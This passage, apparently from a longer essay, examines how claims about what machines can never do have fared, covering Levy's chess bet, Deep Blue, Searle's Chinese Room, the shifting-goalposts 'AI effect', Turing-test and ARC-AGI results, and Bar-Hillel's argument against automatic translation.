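Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. Papert readily agreed that computers have limits, since they cannot draw a round square, and neither can people. But knowing that a limit exists doesn't help a researcher who doesn't know where it is. He also thought that Dreyfus argued for the first claim by using "intelligence" in two senses. Dreyfus had written that a machine betting on horses must ignore some facts that might matter, such as a jockey's quarrel with the owner, and so will sometimes do worse than an intelligent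 human. Papert replied that the same is true of any human bettor. The argument shows only that machines cannot have an intelligence that never misses anything, but Dreyfus used it against people who hoped to give machines ordinary intelligence. The novelist made the same mistake with the word "author".

Dreyfus claimed that AI had stagnated, and Papert asked how anyone was to measure progress and how much of it would show that Dreyfus was wrong. He raised the same problem with the term "significant developments", using the chess program Mac Hack as an example. If Dreyfus called Mac Hack insignificant because it was not world champion and did not think like a person, he was predicting only that machines would not be superhuman, and researchers who hoped for ordinary competence were not deluded. If he called it significant, his method for finding the limits of machines had already failed once,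 and nobody had reason to trust it on translation or vision.

Papert saw behind all this a bad habit of asking questions in the form "can computers play chess, yes or no?" Some computers can play chess to some degree, so answering "no" after watching a weak program can make poor play look like a fundamental limit, while answering "yes" may seem to promise a champion. Papert wanted to know which computers could play, and how well. He complained that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, without asking what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do.

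Chess players already had what he was asking for, because they rate one another on a numerical scale. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, the usual formula gives the share of the points that the stronger player should expect, with a draw counted as half a point:

expected share = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Under the Elo system, a player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 0.76. Forecasters can therefore specify a rating and a year without deciding when a program has begun to "play chess".

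Armstrong and colleagues gave Dreyfus much more credit than Papert did. They found his 1965 paper remarkably prescient for an outsider's. Dreyfus foresaw that the optimism of the time would fade and that computers would have great trouble with ambiguity and context. He also noticed how much people do unconsciously when they recognize things. But they thought he pushed his conclusions too far when he argued that the limit was near and that no work with digital computers could contribute directly to intelligent machines. They disregarded his later statement that he had never claimed AI's achievements were impossible, because the 1965 text strongly suggests a limit on progress.

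They also credit Dreyfus with seeing that decent chess computers were a long way off, but how far off depends on what "decent" means. He had to wait about two years for a program that could hold its own in a local tournament, and thirty-two for one that could beat the world champion. Papert's point about degrees applies again, and here it partly supports Dreyfus.

### Levy's wager

In 1968 David Levy, then the Scottish chess champion, beat the AI researcher John McCarthy in a friendly game at a party. McCarthy replied that a program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy, who had easily beaten a chess program a few weeks earlier, thought this was nonsense and offered to bet £500, more than half his yearly salary. As he recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), McCarthy took half the bet and their host, Donald Michie, took the other half. Papert joined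 for £250 about a year later, after saying he would have bet on five years. The stakes eventually reached £1,250.

This was a well-formed empirical claim. It specified the player and a deadline of the end of August 1978, and the two sides did not have to agree on what chess requires or what thinking is. But nobody wrote the terms down, and "beat" could have meant winning a single game or a match.

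In 1978 Levy played a six-game match in Toronto against Chess 4.7, the strongest challenger, to settle the bet. He nearly lost the first game but drew it, then won the next two with quiet moves whose purpose lay further ahead than the program could search. Comfortably ahead, he tried a sharp, risky opening in the fourth game to see what would happen, and lost. He went back to quiet moves, won the fifth and took the match by 3½ to 1½. McCarthy, Michie and Papert accepted that he had won the bet, but a fourth man, who had joined later, never paid. If the bet had been on a single game, a loss like the one in the fourth might have cost Levy his money.

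Levy judged the program to be at least 200 rating points weaker than himself. He scored 70% in their five games, which by the formula above corresponds to a lead of about 150 rating points, though five games are too few to measure the gap well. Either way, the result did not come close to showing that computers couldn't play chess.

McCarthy sent a cheque and a friendly letter. He wrote that he did not mind losing, because he had expected an intelligent program to beat Levy, and the real progress had come from brute-force programs. His forecast had been partly about how the program would work, but the bet covered only whether it would win. If Chess 4.7 had won the match, McCarthy would have won the bet even though he did not consider the program intelligent.

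Levy won a second, five-year bet by beating the program Cray Blitz in 1984. By then he could see that programs were improving seriously, and he made no more bets, though he offered a prize to the first team whose program won a match against him. In 1989 he lost all four games to Deep Thought, as he had predicted. The defeat doesn't count against his 1968 prediction. He and Dreyfus had seen much the same weak programs, but Levy concluded only that none would beat him within ten years, which turned out to be about as much as the evidence supported. Papert, who had harshly criticized Dreyfus's forecasts, lost £250 because he overestimated how quickly programs would improve.

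### Hofstadter's conjecture and Deep Blue

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program that could only play chess would ever beat everyone at it. He thought a program that could beat everyone would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because chess bored it and it would rather talk about poetry. The claim has no date, but a program that beat everyone at chess and could do nothing else would falsify it. In 1984, a conference panel still could not agree on the simpler question of whether a computer would ever defeat the best human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*.

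IBM's Deep Blue played the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996. It won the first game but lost the match. In May 1997 an improved version won a second match by 3½ to 2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws.

Deep Blue's method was mostly the counting out that Dreyfus had described. From the current position, it generated possible moves, the replies to them, and the replies to those. It scored the position at the end of each line on such things as the pieces left and the safety of the kings. Then it worked backward, assuming that each side would choose its best move, and played the move that led to the best score it could count on. It also had a library of opening moves. It examined about 200 million possibilities a second. At that rate, the 729 million lines mentioned earlier would take less than four seconds, but looking ahead one more move by each side would take nearly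 an hour, so the program also had to discard lines that were not worth pursuing. Simon counted this as the selectivity he had been looking for, mixed with brute force in a different proportion from a human player's.

This also shows the flaw in Dreyfus's dilemma about danger. A program does not need a definition of danger that covers every indirect consequence if it can play out the consequences and score the resulting positions. Dreyfus had called the objection to doing so practical, and IBM overcame it.

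Drew McDermott (1997) observed in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* that the same machine could not recognize a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won. Hofstadter's conjecture was therefore false. Strictly, one six-game match does not show that a program can beat every player, but later chess programs that were just as narrow removed that doubt. McDermott, who taught AI, also reported his own failed forecast. After the 1996 match, he had told his students that it would be many years before computers could challenge the best players.

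Hofstadter had changed his mind before the second match. "I used to think chess required thought," he said in The Spokesman-Review in 1996. "Now, I realize it doesn't." In the same article, Simon said he would call what Deep Blue did thinking. The two men did not disagree about how the machine worked. Both could start from the old assumption that only a thinking thing can play superb chess, and when Deep Blue did so, Simon could keep the assumption while Hofstadter gave it up.

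The match could refute Hofstadter's conjecture because people can test a machine for general intelligence without using chess, for example by asking it to discuss poetry. There was no agreed test for thinking that was also independent of chess, so Hofstadter's retreat can look like either a discovery about chess or an example of the AI effect, in which people stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once machines can do it.

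### Whether Deep Blue was playing chess

In 1996, John Searle saw no reason to revise his views because of computer chess. He told a reporter that chess is mathematically trivial because both players can see everything and every position has a best move. He considered a machine that plays chess better than people no more important than a pocket calculator that adds better than they do. He said that human intelligence requires consciousness, and asked whether the computer worried about its next move.

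In a 1999 essay in *The New York Review of Books*, he went further and argued that Deep Blue had not been playing chess at all. He adapted his Chinese Room, imagining a man who knows nothing about chess and sits in a room with a rule book. People pass in symbols that stand for positions, though the man has no idea of this. He looks up what to do and passes other symbols back. If the book is good enough he will win games, but he doesn't understand chess, and Searle held that a computer is in the same situation. The argument can be set out like this:

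1. To play chess, a player has to understand the symbols as pieces, positions and moves.
2. A computer manipulates symbols without understanding them.
3. So Deep Blue was not playing chess.

No result in New York could have counted against Searle's argument, which allowed from the start that the man in the room wins his games. The first premise defines what counts as playing, so the conclusion is a definitional limit on any machine that lacks understanding. Whether machines lack understanding is a real question, but a chess score isn't evidence either way.

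In 1997, McDermott had already answered a related argument, made by many commentators, that Deep Blue showed no intelligence because it searched "blindly". He replied that the steps of any process look blind if examined closely enough. Each neuron in a brain does something simple, and an explanation of intelligence that relied on unexplained intelligent parts would not explain much. Suppose that a grandmaster's skill consists largely in comparing the position with 10,000 others he has studied. We call him insightful because the right one "just occurs" to him. A computer that laboriously checked all 10,000 and got the same result would be using the same method, but we could see the steps. McDermott compared people who deny that Deep Blue thinks about chess to someone who denies that an aeroplane flies because its wings stay still.

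This is a good answer to anyone who argues that a machine can't be intelligent because its individual steps are mechanical. McDermott also thought breadth was essential to intelligence, so he considered Deep Blue, which contained a lot of knowledge about one tiny subject, at most "a little bit" intelligent.

McDermott's aeroplane comparison is a weaker answer to Searle, who objects that the machine has no conscious mind to understand the moves, however the program finds them. McDermott set awareness aside as something to explain later. His comparison works if "think", like "fly", means getting a certain result by whatever means, but Searle denies this. Hofstadter had used nearly the same comparison a year earlier to support the opposite conclusion, saying that one can bypass deep thinking in chess "the way you can fly without flapping your wings". The comparison can illustrate either view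 without supporting it, because flapping stood for thought itself in Hofstadter's version and for the human way of thinking in McDermott's.

If Searle and McDermott could not use the words "play" and "think", they could agree about Deep Blue's moves, the score, the search and the machine's inability to do anything except chess. They might still disagree about whether a program could ever be conscious, but neither believed that Deep Blue was conscious.

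The claims in this long argument therefore fared very differently in May 1997:

| Year | Claim | Effect of the 1997 match |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | A computer will be world champion within ten years | None, since the claim had failed thirty years earlier |
| 1965 | Significant progress in chess needs a new kind of computer | Refuted, as Deep Blue was digital |
| 1965 | Human players zero in before they count out | None, since the match tested no theory of how people play |
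| 1968 | No program will beat Levy within ten years | None, since Levy had already won |
| 1979 | Only a generally intelligent program could beat everyone | Refuted, once later programs had confirmed the result |
| 1996 | Computers will need many years to challenge the best players | Refuted |
| 1999 | Deep Blue was not playing chess | None, since the argument allows for any score |

Searle could have made his argument just as well if Kasparov had won every game, so accepting the argument beforehand would have given no one a reason to bet on Kasparov.

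## Changing the standard after a machine has met it

Hofstadter's change of mind about chess fits a pattern that observers of AI had noticed long before. In *Machines Who Think*, a history of the field, Pamela McCorduck wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, a chorus of critics replied that this wasn't thinking. She added that once a technique worked, engineers put it to use in business and stopped calling it AI, which left AI researchers with only the unsolved problems. This happened with reading printed text and recognizing speech. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told *Wired* in 2002 that each time researchers figure out a piece of intelligence, "it stops being magical" and people call it just a computation.

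The computer scientist Larry Tesler summarized the AI effect in one sentence. Hofstadter quoted it in 1979 as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", but Tesler later said his actual words were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet".

The first version describes a field of research. It resembles Elaine Rich's definition of AI research as the attempt to get computers to do whatever people do better "at the moment". *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) criticizes Rich's definition for depending on the date and on what people are good at. That would be a serious fault in a definition of intelligence, but researchers can reasonably define a field by its unsolved problems.

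Tesler's own version is about an ability, intelligence. Taken literally, it makes "no machine is intelligent" a definitional limit, because anything a machine succeeds at no longer counts as intelligence. Tesler was presumably mocking people who use the word this way.

### From a prediction to a definition

An empirical limit can turn into a definitional one in four steps:

1. Someone names a standard, for example by saying that only an intelligent machine could beat every chess player, and that no machine will.
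2. A machine meets the standard.
3. The speaker narrows the term, so that "intelligent" now also requires understanding the game.
4. The speaker goes on saying that no machine is intelligent, as if nothing had happened.

A speaker who says machines cannot do something, then narrows the term after a machine does it, can keep repeating the same sentence even though the original prediction was wrong. Narrowing the term once may only replace one testable claim with another, since the new requirement might be testable too. The claim becomes definitional when the speaker is ready to narrow the term again after any success.

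This move is popularly called "no true Scotsman", a name that comes from the philosopher Antony Flew. In *Thinking About Thinking* (1975), he imagined a Scot, Hamish McDonald, who reads about a sex maniac in Brighton and declares that no Scotsman would do such a thing. The next day McDonald reads about a man in Aberdeen who has done worse, and says that no *true* Scotsman would. Flew had complained in an earlier book that a rash generalization could in this way be "transformed while you wait into an impotent tautology". Unlike McDonald's first claim, his second can't be used to predict what men in Aberdeen will do, because he has to know how a man has behaved before he can say whether the man is a true Scotsman.

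Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of mathematics, studied the same move in *Proofs and Refutations*, which he first published in the 1960s. His example is Euler's formula for polyhedra, solids with flat faces:

corners − edges + faces = 2

A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. In Lakatos's imaginary classroom, a student produces a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it, which gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Another student, Delta, answers that this is not a polyhedron, because a polyhedron is a single surface and the hollow cube has two. Someone then joins two triangular pyramids along an edge, which gives 6 − 11 + 8 = 3. Delta then adds to the definition that exactly two faces must meet at every edge.

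Lakatos called this *monster-barring*. Delta's definitions are respectable, but he produces each one only when he has a monster to exclude, and nobody learns why the formula fails for it. Lakatos preferred to go back to the proof. The classic proof involves removing one face and stretching the rest of the surface flat, which is impossible with the hollow cube. Adding the condition "can be flattened in this way" to the theorem also excludes the hollow cube, but this condition comes from the reason the formula works, and mathematicians can apply it to solids nobody has thought of yet.

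He also noticed that the person with the counterexample may be the one changing the word's meaning. Perhaps nobody had ever meant "polyhedron" to include a hollow cube. Likewise, an engineer who calls a program intelligent because it wins at chess may be stretching "intelligent" rather than showing that a sceptic has changed the standard. We could use Chalmers's procedure to tell which has happened if someone had asked the sceptic about such a program beforehand.

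### Experiments on what people count as human

McCorduck, Tesler and Brooks were reporting remarks they had heard. The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin (2023) looked for the effect in experiments. They had noticed that people talked defensively about AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go, and that the conversation would drift to what AI could not yet do.

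*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes how researchers listed 20 human traits. They thought people share ten of these with AI, such as using logic, using language, remembering things and recognizing faces. The other ten seemed distinctive of people, such as having a sense of humour, holding beliefs, being moral and having relationships. A survey of 200 people supported the division, as respondents thought humans were more capable than AI on all 20 traits, but only slightly more capable on the shared ones.

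The researchers then divided about 800 people into two groups. One group read an article about the AI revolution, and the other read one about the remarkable qualities of trees. Both groups then rated how essential each trait is to being human. The group that read about AI gave the distinctive traits higher ratings. The series had five studies and 5,111 participants. Some later studies tested rival explanations, such as that participants had guessed what the researchers wanted. In the last study, just mentioning AI advances produced the shift.

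Santoro and Monin had also expected people to rate the shared traits as less essential after reading about AI, but those who had read about it still considered logic as essential as the others did.

The study is therefore weaker evidence for moved goalposts than its fame suggests. In the four steps above, the speaker stops accepting a standard once a machine has met it, but these participants kept the old traits and gave more weight to others. They were also rating what is essential to being human rather than what counts as intelligence, and none had made a prediction that then failed. The experiments show a pressure that could lead someone to take step 3, but no participant took all four steps. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin add that they tested people in the months before ChatGPT became widely known, and they wonder whether regular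 users still feel threatened.

Cha, Baek and colleagues (2020) found much the same pattern in earlier experiments, reported in *Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness*. They first found that a Go champion's defeat by an AI threatened people's view of humans as rational and refined. They then prompted some participants to compare humans with machines. Those participants were more inclined than a control group to see traits like emotional responsiveness as uniquely human and to think people surpass machines in them. Both teams drew on social identity theory, which holds that people define their own group partly by contrast with others.

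*Moving the Goal Posts* extends this to the judgment of human work. It examined discussions in Reddit art forums and reviews on the art site Artnet, and found that after ChatGPT's release writers gave more weight to criteria that do not apply to AI. This shift could have several causes, because other things changed in the art world over the same period. The paper also reports a preregistered experiment, in which people who first judged an AI-made sculpture gave more weight to such criteria when judging a human-made one than people who saw only human work.

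Not every comparison with machines has this effect. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports experiments on artificial agents with social and emotional abilities. People credited these agents with a humanlike mind and then judged real employees to be less human, as if the two had become more alike. The contrast returned when the agents had abilities that no human has. Since current chatbots are very sociable, it is hard to say which of the two effects they produce more often.

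Some behaviour that looks like changing the standard is just prudence. Kellogg Insight, a publication of Northwestern University's business school, describes experiments in which people who read about the threat of automation became more interested in employers who advertised a creative culture. Someone who expects machines to take over analytical work has good reason to prefer such employers, whatever they think intelligence is.

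### When a test deserves to be dropped

Changing a standard after a machine has met it can be reasonable, because some standards are bad and people can discover this when a machine meets them.

A bad standard lacks what psychologists call *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955, when psychologists were arguing about how to justify tests of traits that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence and anxiety. If a mathematics exam is written in Latin, a fine mathematician who knows no Latin will fail it, and a Latinist who has seen the answers will pass. Both scores are accurate, but they don't measure mathematical ability.

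A test can also be valid for people but not for machines. Human abilities tend to occur together. Almost anyone who plays chess at a high level can also hold a conversation, follow a recipe and recognize a rook, so a person's chess results are some evidence of wider abilities. Deep Blue's results were not, because it could play chess but do none of those other things.

Bayes' rule shows why a forecaster may be justified in dropping a test after learning that a narrow program can pass it. Suppose that in 1979 a forecaster thought a generally intelligent program would have a 50% chance of beating the world champion, and a narrow one a 1% chance. A win would have favoured general intelligence by 50 to 1. Later the forecaster learns that fast search is enough to win, and decides that a narrow program's chance was also about 50%. The ratio falls to 1 to 1, so a win is no evidence of general intelligence.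 The forecaster has revised the estimate of what a win indicates but kept the same definition of "intelligence". The 1% estimate was still a mistake, and any prediction that relied on it still failed.

We also have a reason to expect such mistakes. The roboticist Moravec wrote in 1988 that it is "comparatively easy" to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. He argued that natural selection has been improving sight and movement for a very long time, so we see and move without effort and don't notice how complicated these abilities are. Abstract thought, in his view, is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and feels hard because we are not very good at it.

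If Moravec was right, people who test intelligence with tasks that feel hard will keep choosing tasks that suit machines. Brooks remarked that early researchers had equated intelligence with what "highly educated male scientists found challenging", such as chess and proving theorems. They did not count telling a cup from a chair, which a four-year-old does without trying.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has objected that Moravec's observation is about which problems AI researchers find worth working on, and doesn't predict which ones will be hard for machines. Tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hopeless for both, get little attention. Parts of the observation are also out of date, since by 2023 Santoro and Monin could list recognizing faces among the traits that people share with AI. A more cautious point still holds, that the difficulty of a task for people is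 a poor guide to what a machine needs in order to do it.

### Four checks on a revised standard

Someone who drops a standard because it measured the wrong thing may use exactly the same words as someone who drops it because a machine met it. Four questions help to tell them apart:

1. Did the person announce the revision before the result?
2. Is there a reason for it that would still hold if the machine had failed?
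3. Does the person apply the revised standard to people too?
4. Does the revised claim make a new prediction?

The first check is the hardest to fake, but it is too strict to use alone because it would rule out learning from a surprise. Delta fails the second check, and Lakatos's flattening condition passes it. A common complaint that Monin mentions, that an AI's achievement is "just mimicry and pattern matching", fails the third check. People also learn by imitation, so anyone who makes this complaint has to explain why it doesn't count against a child learning to talk.

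The fourth check matters most for a forecaster, because a person who fails the first three but offers a new, dated prediction has at least given others something to test.

### GPT-4.5 passes a Turing test

In 2025 a program met the most famous standard, the Turing test. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 psychology students and 158 online workers. In each of 1,023 games, an interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. Some programs had instructions to adopt the persona of a slightly nerdy 19-year-old who uses slang, mostly answers in fewer than five words and doesn't pretend to know much about the world.

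| Program | Interrogator took it for the human | Interrogator was right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 79% |

Jones and Bergen counted a program as passing if interrogators did no better than chance. GPT-4.5 with its persona exceeded that standard, as interrogators picked it over the real person almost three times out of four. Turing's forecast was less demanding, since he expected only that by about 2000 interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time. On the combined figures, GPT-4.5 met that forecast even without the persona, about 25 years after the date he gave.

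Deni Ellis Béchard wrote later that year in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* that the achievement "barely made the news". He quotes a friend who thinks most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike. If the friend is right, the standard has changed, which raises the question of whether the change was fair.

Doubts about the test predate the result: Jones and Bergen cite critics who argued as early as 1964 that human judges are too easily fooled. People who agreed with those critics at the time can dismiss the result without changing their standard, but someone who thought the test decisive in 2020 and worthless in 2025 has changed theirs.

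Other good reasons to doubt the test don't depend on GPT-4.5's success. Interrogators took ELIZA, which follows simple rules, for the human in almost a quarter of its games, sometimes because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. They mostly made small talk, and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's success rate, partly by instructing it to seem less knowledgeable. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game tests humanlikeness and is not a direct test of intelligence. They add that superficial tricks alone could not have won it, because the program had to seem more human than a real person each time. I think they conclude this too quickly, because a program can win over an interrogator who judges by typing style just by imitating how people type.

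The revision passes the third check easily. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) used a simpler version of the game, where a judge talks to one partner at a time. Judges recognized real people as human only 67% of the time, but nobody concluded that the people they misjudged lacked intelligence.

The problem is the fourth check, because merely dismissing the result predicts nothing. Someone who thinks that five minutes with a stranger is too easy a test could predict that interrogators would still identify the machine under harder conditions. Jones and Bergen suggest longer games, expert interrogators and rewards for correct answers. The software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor made such a prediction in 2002, when he bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass a test with two-hour interviews by 2029. Kapor may lose the bet, but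 he can't be accused of changing the standard afterward, because he set it in advance.

Some of the silence may have come from people expecting the result rather than changing the standard. By 2025 hundreds of millions of people had talked to chatbots, and expected results don't make much news.

### ARC-AGI and its successors

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Each of its 1,000 puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet kept 200 puzzles private so that nobody could train a program on them. He argued that developers can make a program skilled at almost any single task, including chess, with enough programming or training data. He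 therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and wanted puzzles that nobody could prepare for.

In the same paper, Chollet wrote that he had not established the test's validity, meaning whether scores predict performance on anything else, and he worried that the puzzle set was too small and varied too little. A 2020 contest supported his concerns. The winning program solved only about a fifth of the private puzzles, but it did so largely by trying many combinations of simple operations, and all the entries together solved about half.

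In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on the ARC-AGI test, and 87.5% with far more computing power. Chollet announced the result himself and wrote that "Passing ARC-AGI does not equate to achieving AGI". He said that a second version had been in the works since 2022, and that early data suggested o3 might score below 30% on it.

ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025. It kept the grid format, but many of its puzzles combine several rules or use a rule that depends on context. The organizers tested the puzzles on more than 400 people and made sure at least two people solved each one within two attempts. The version of o3 that OpenAI released the next month scored about 3%. By early 2026 the best models solved most of the puzzles.

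In July 2025, while the best models were still failing most of ARC-AGI-2, the organizers showed the first parts of its successor, ARC-AGI-3, which consists of small games without instructions. The player has to experiment to discover the goal and how to reach it, and the scoring compares the number of actions the player takes with the number people need.

The changes to ARC-AGI do much better on the four checks than Hamish McDonald's redefinition of "Scotsman". Work on each new version began before programs had mastered the previous one. The puzzles' weakness to brute force became known in 2020, and it would have been a reason to write new ones even if o3 had failed. People also take every version of the test. Chollet's forecast about o3 was specific, risky and correct.

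However, the organizers added "AGI" to the test's name when they launched a prize in 2024. Anyone who reads that a model has beaten ARC-AGI will naturally conclude that the model has reached AGI, a conclusion Chollet rejects.

A bigger problem is that the organizers choose tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI, which in effect builds Rich's "at the moment" into the test. A low score on the day of release is therefore partly a result of the selection, and is weak evidence of how far machines are from general intelligence. How fast scores rise afterward is more informative, because the organizers don't control that.

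Chollet has also said that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This commits him to an endpoint, but the claim that such a task still exists is as hard to refute as the claim that a machine will some day do X. Limiting the search would make the claim testable. For example, one could predict that ten puzzle designers, given all of 2028, will find a task that nine out of ten adults can do and the best available model cannot. If they found none, the prediction would be false.

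## Translation: an impossibility argument that named its own test

A claim that machines will never be able to do something is much easier to check when it comes with a specific task. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel (1960) gave a six-word English sentence that he thought no computer program could properly translate. He had followed machine translation for most of a decade and had come to believe that researchers were misleading themselves and the agencies that paid them. In his view, they were insisting on full automation when they could have been building systems that shared the work with people.

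### The box in the pen

In Bar-Hillel's example, a boy called John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. "The box was in the pen," the story continues, and John is very happy. "Pen" could mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. A French translator, who would write *plume* only for the writing tool, has to choose. The argument goes like this:

1. To translate the sentence, one has to know which kind of pen it mentions.
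2. The other words in the story do not settle this. Readers settle it because they know that a toy box fits into a playpen but not into a writing pen.
3. A computer lacks this knowledge, and nobody could supply it without supplying knowledge of practically everything.
4. So no program can choose the right meaning, except by a trick that fails on the next example.
5. Texts contain such sentences, at least now and then.
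6. So a computer that translates without human help cannot match a qualified translator.

The second step was a real contribution. In 1949 Warren Weaver, whose memorandum started much of the research, had suggested that a machine could work out the meaning of an ambiguous word from enough of the words on either side. Bar-Hillel replied that this was true of intelligent readers, and that Weaver had tacitly assumed it was also true of computers. A longer story about John would not help a machine that had no information about the sizes of things.

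Step 3 combines the fact that no translation program in 1960 had the knowledge in question with the prediction that none ever would. When colleagues suggested giving the machine this knowledge, Bar-Hillel answered that it would then need a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical". He argued that people know infinitely many facts, in a sense, since anyone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. But he acknowledged that people infer these facts rather than store them all. He could imagine a machine doing the same, so his remaining objection was that nobody had yet made a serious proposal for getting a machine to draw such inferences when a person would.

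That may have been a fair report on the research of 1960, but it can't support step 4, where Bar-Hillel wrote that "no existing or imaginable program" would find the right meaning. The argument's conclusion is an empirical limit, although it reads like a proof and is titled a demonstration. The evidence is that nobody at the time knew how to do something.

Bar-Hillel's claim made an exception for tricks. A programmer could add a rule that "pen" means a playpen whenever a box is in it, and Bar-Hillel would have dismissed the rule as "completely arbitrary and ad hoc". Someone who wanted to protect the claim could say the same about any program that succeeded, but Bar-Hillel explained how to recognize a trick by trying another sentence. He supplied a pair, "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen". A program that relies on neighbouring words will take "pen" to mean the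 writing tool both times. His claim could therefore be tested by giving a program new sentences of this kind and seeing whether it does as well as a reader.

### From "the near future" to "never"

Seven years earlier, Bar-Hillel (1953), in *Machine Translation*, had been more careful. He wrote that fully automatic, highly accurate translation seemed out of the question "in the near future", and that it would require machines that could store trillions of bits, new programming techniques that made machines much more efficient by learning, or some combination of the two.

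This version is much more useful to a forecaster because it includes conditions to watch for. Both have now been met, since an ordinary laptop can hold a trillion bits (125 gigabytes) and translation systems learn from millions of translated sentences. Someone who had read only the 1960 argument would not have known that these conditions mattered, because it covers people supplying a machine with facts but not a machine learning them itself.

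Bar-Hillel went further again in a 1962 article for the *Times Literary Supplement*, predicting that the quality of fully automatic translation, even of scientific texts, "will never approach that of qualified human translators". He also wrote that the field was unlikely to leave its impasse "without a radical change in the whole approach", which sounds more like his 1953 article.

Macklovitch (1996), in *The Future of MT is Now and Bar-Hillel was (almost entirely) Right*, quotes both remarks and proposes to settle the bets. When he gave the paper in 1995, machine translation had by his estimate at most 5% of the world market, because correcting the output usually cost too much. Some experimental programs could draw inferences from facts about the world, but only in tiny artificial domains. Macklovitch distinguishes a narrow reading of the 1960 argument, that the researchers of the time could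 not reach their goal, from a broad one, that nobody ever would. Thirty-five years of disappointment are good evidence for the narrow reading but could not establish the broad one, and the change of approach that Bar-Hillel had asked for was still to come.

### How good is "high quality"?

"Fully automatic" means that nobody edits the text before the machine gets it or corrects the translation afterward. "High quality" is harder to define. In a 1964 book that reprints the pen argument, Bar-Hillel explained that by 100% quality he meant "the end product of an average human translator", mistakes included, and that he was comparing only averages. The passage appears in Lehmann and Stachowitz's *Feasibility Study on Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, which the US Air Force commissioned.

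This explanation makes the claim easier to test, but step 6 no longer follows from step 5. If only averages count, a machine can get every sentence like the one about the pen wrong and still match a translator. Suppose an average translator gets 20 sentences in 1,000 wrong, and one sentence in 1,000 depends on knowledge the machine lacks. The machine can get that sentence wrong, make 18 other mistakes and still make fewer than the translator. The argument therefore needs a figure for how common such sentences are. Bar-Hillel admitted that he had no idea, and that whole articles might contain none.

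He also described the human translator as "average" in the explanation, "qualified" in the pen argument and "good" in a paper from around 1970. A machine might match an average translator and fall well short of a good one, so anyone defending the limit could move from one standard to the next without appearing to change the claim.

If someone claims that machine translation can never be good enough but sets no threshold, no improvement can refute the claim. When a program gets 90% of sentences right, a sceptic can point to the other 10%, and when it gets 99% right, to the last 1%. Bar-Hillel came close to making such a claim when he wrote that a few per cent of the work would remain "beyond the reach of every conceivable effort". Human translators also make mistakes, but nobody concludes from this that people cannot translate.

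Bar-Hillel later acknowledged in *Some Reflections on the Present Outlook for High-Quality Machine Translation* that he had used "high quality" in "a much too absolute sense", and that a translation can be good enough for one reader or situation and not for another. Lehmann and Stachowitz give the example of scientists at Oak Ridge, an American research laboratory, who readily understood Russian articles in crude machine translation. Such translation would have been useless to readers of a novel.

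The twenty consultants on the Air Force study could not agree on what "high quality" meant. The study concluded that "quality translations" were achievable in the near future, while Bar-Hillel, who had spoken at one of its conferences, thought the attempt to match a good human translator had reached a dead end. Both could have been right, because the consultants had not settled on a threshold for quality.

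### What the ALPAC committee decided

The best-known verdict on early machine translation came from the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC. The US National Academy of Sciences set up the committee in 1964 to advise the Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation. People often remember its report as the one in which experts declared machine translation hopeless.

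ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concedes that "no one can guarantee" that machine translation will not arrive suddenly or quickly, though the committee thought this very unlikely. It quotes Victor Yngve, a researcher at MIT, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would some day be feasible and economical. It also recommends that research continue "in the name of science".

The committee argued against funding practical systems on grounds of need and cost. It found more translators than work. One government service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The Air Force's system, which relied on people to correct the machine's output, cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, while outside translators charged $33. Uncorrected output cost less but was hard to read. In one test, people who read physics papers in raw machine translation were 21% slower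 than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. The committee added that its attitude might have been different if there had been a pressing need.

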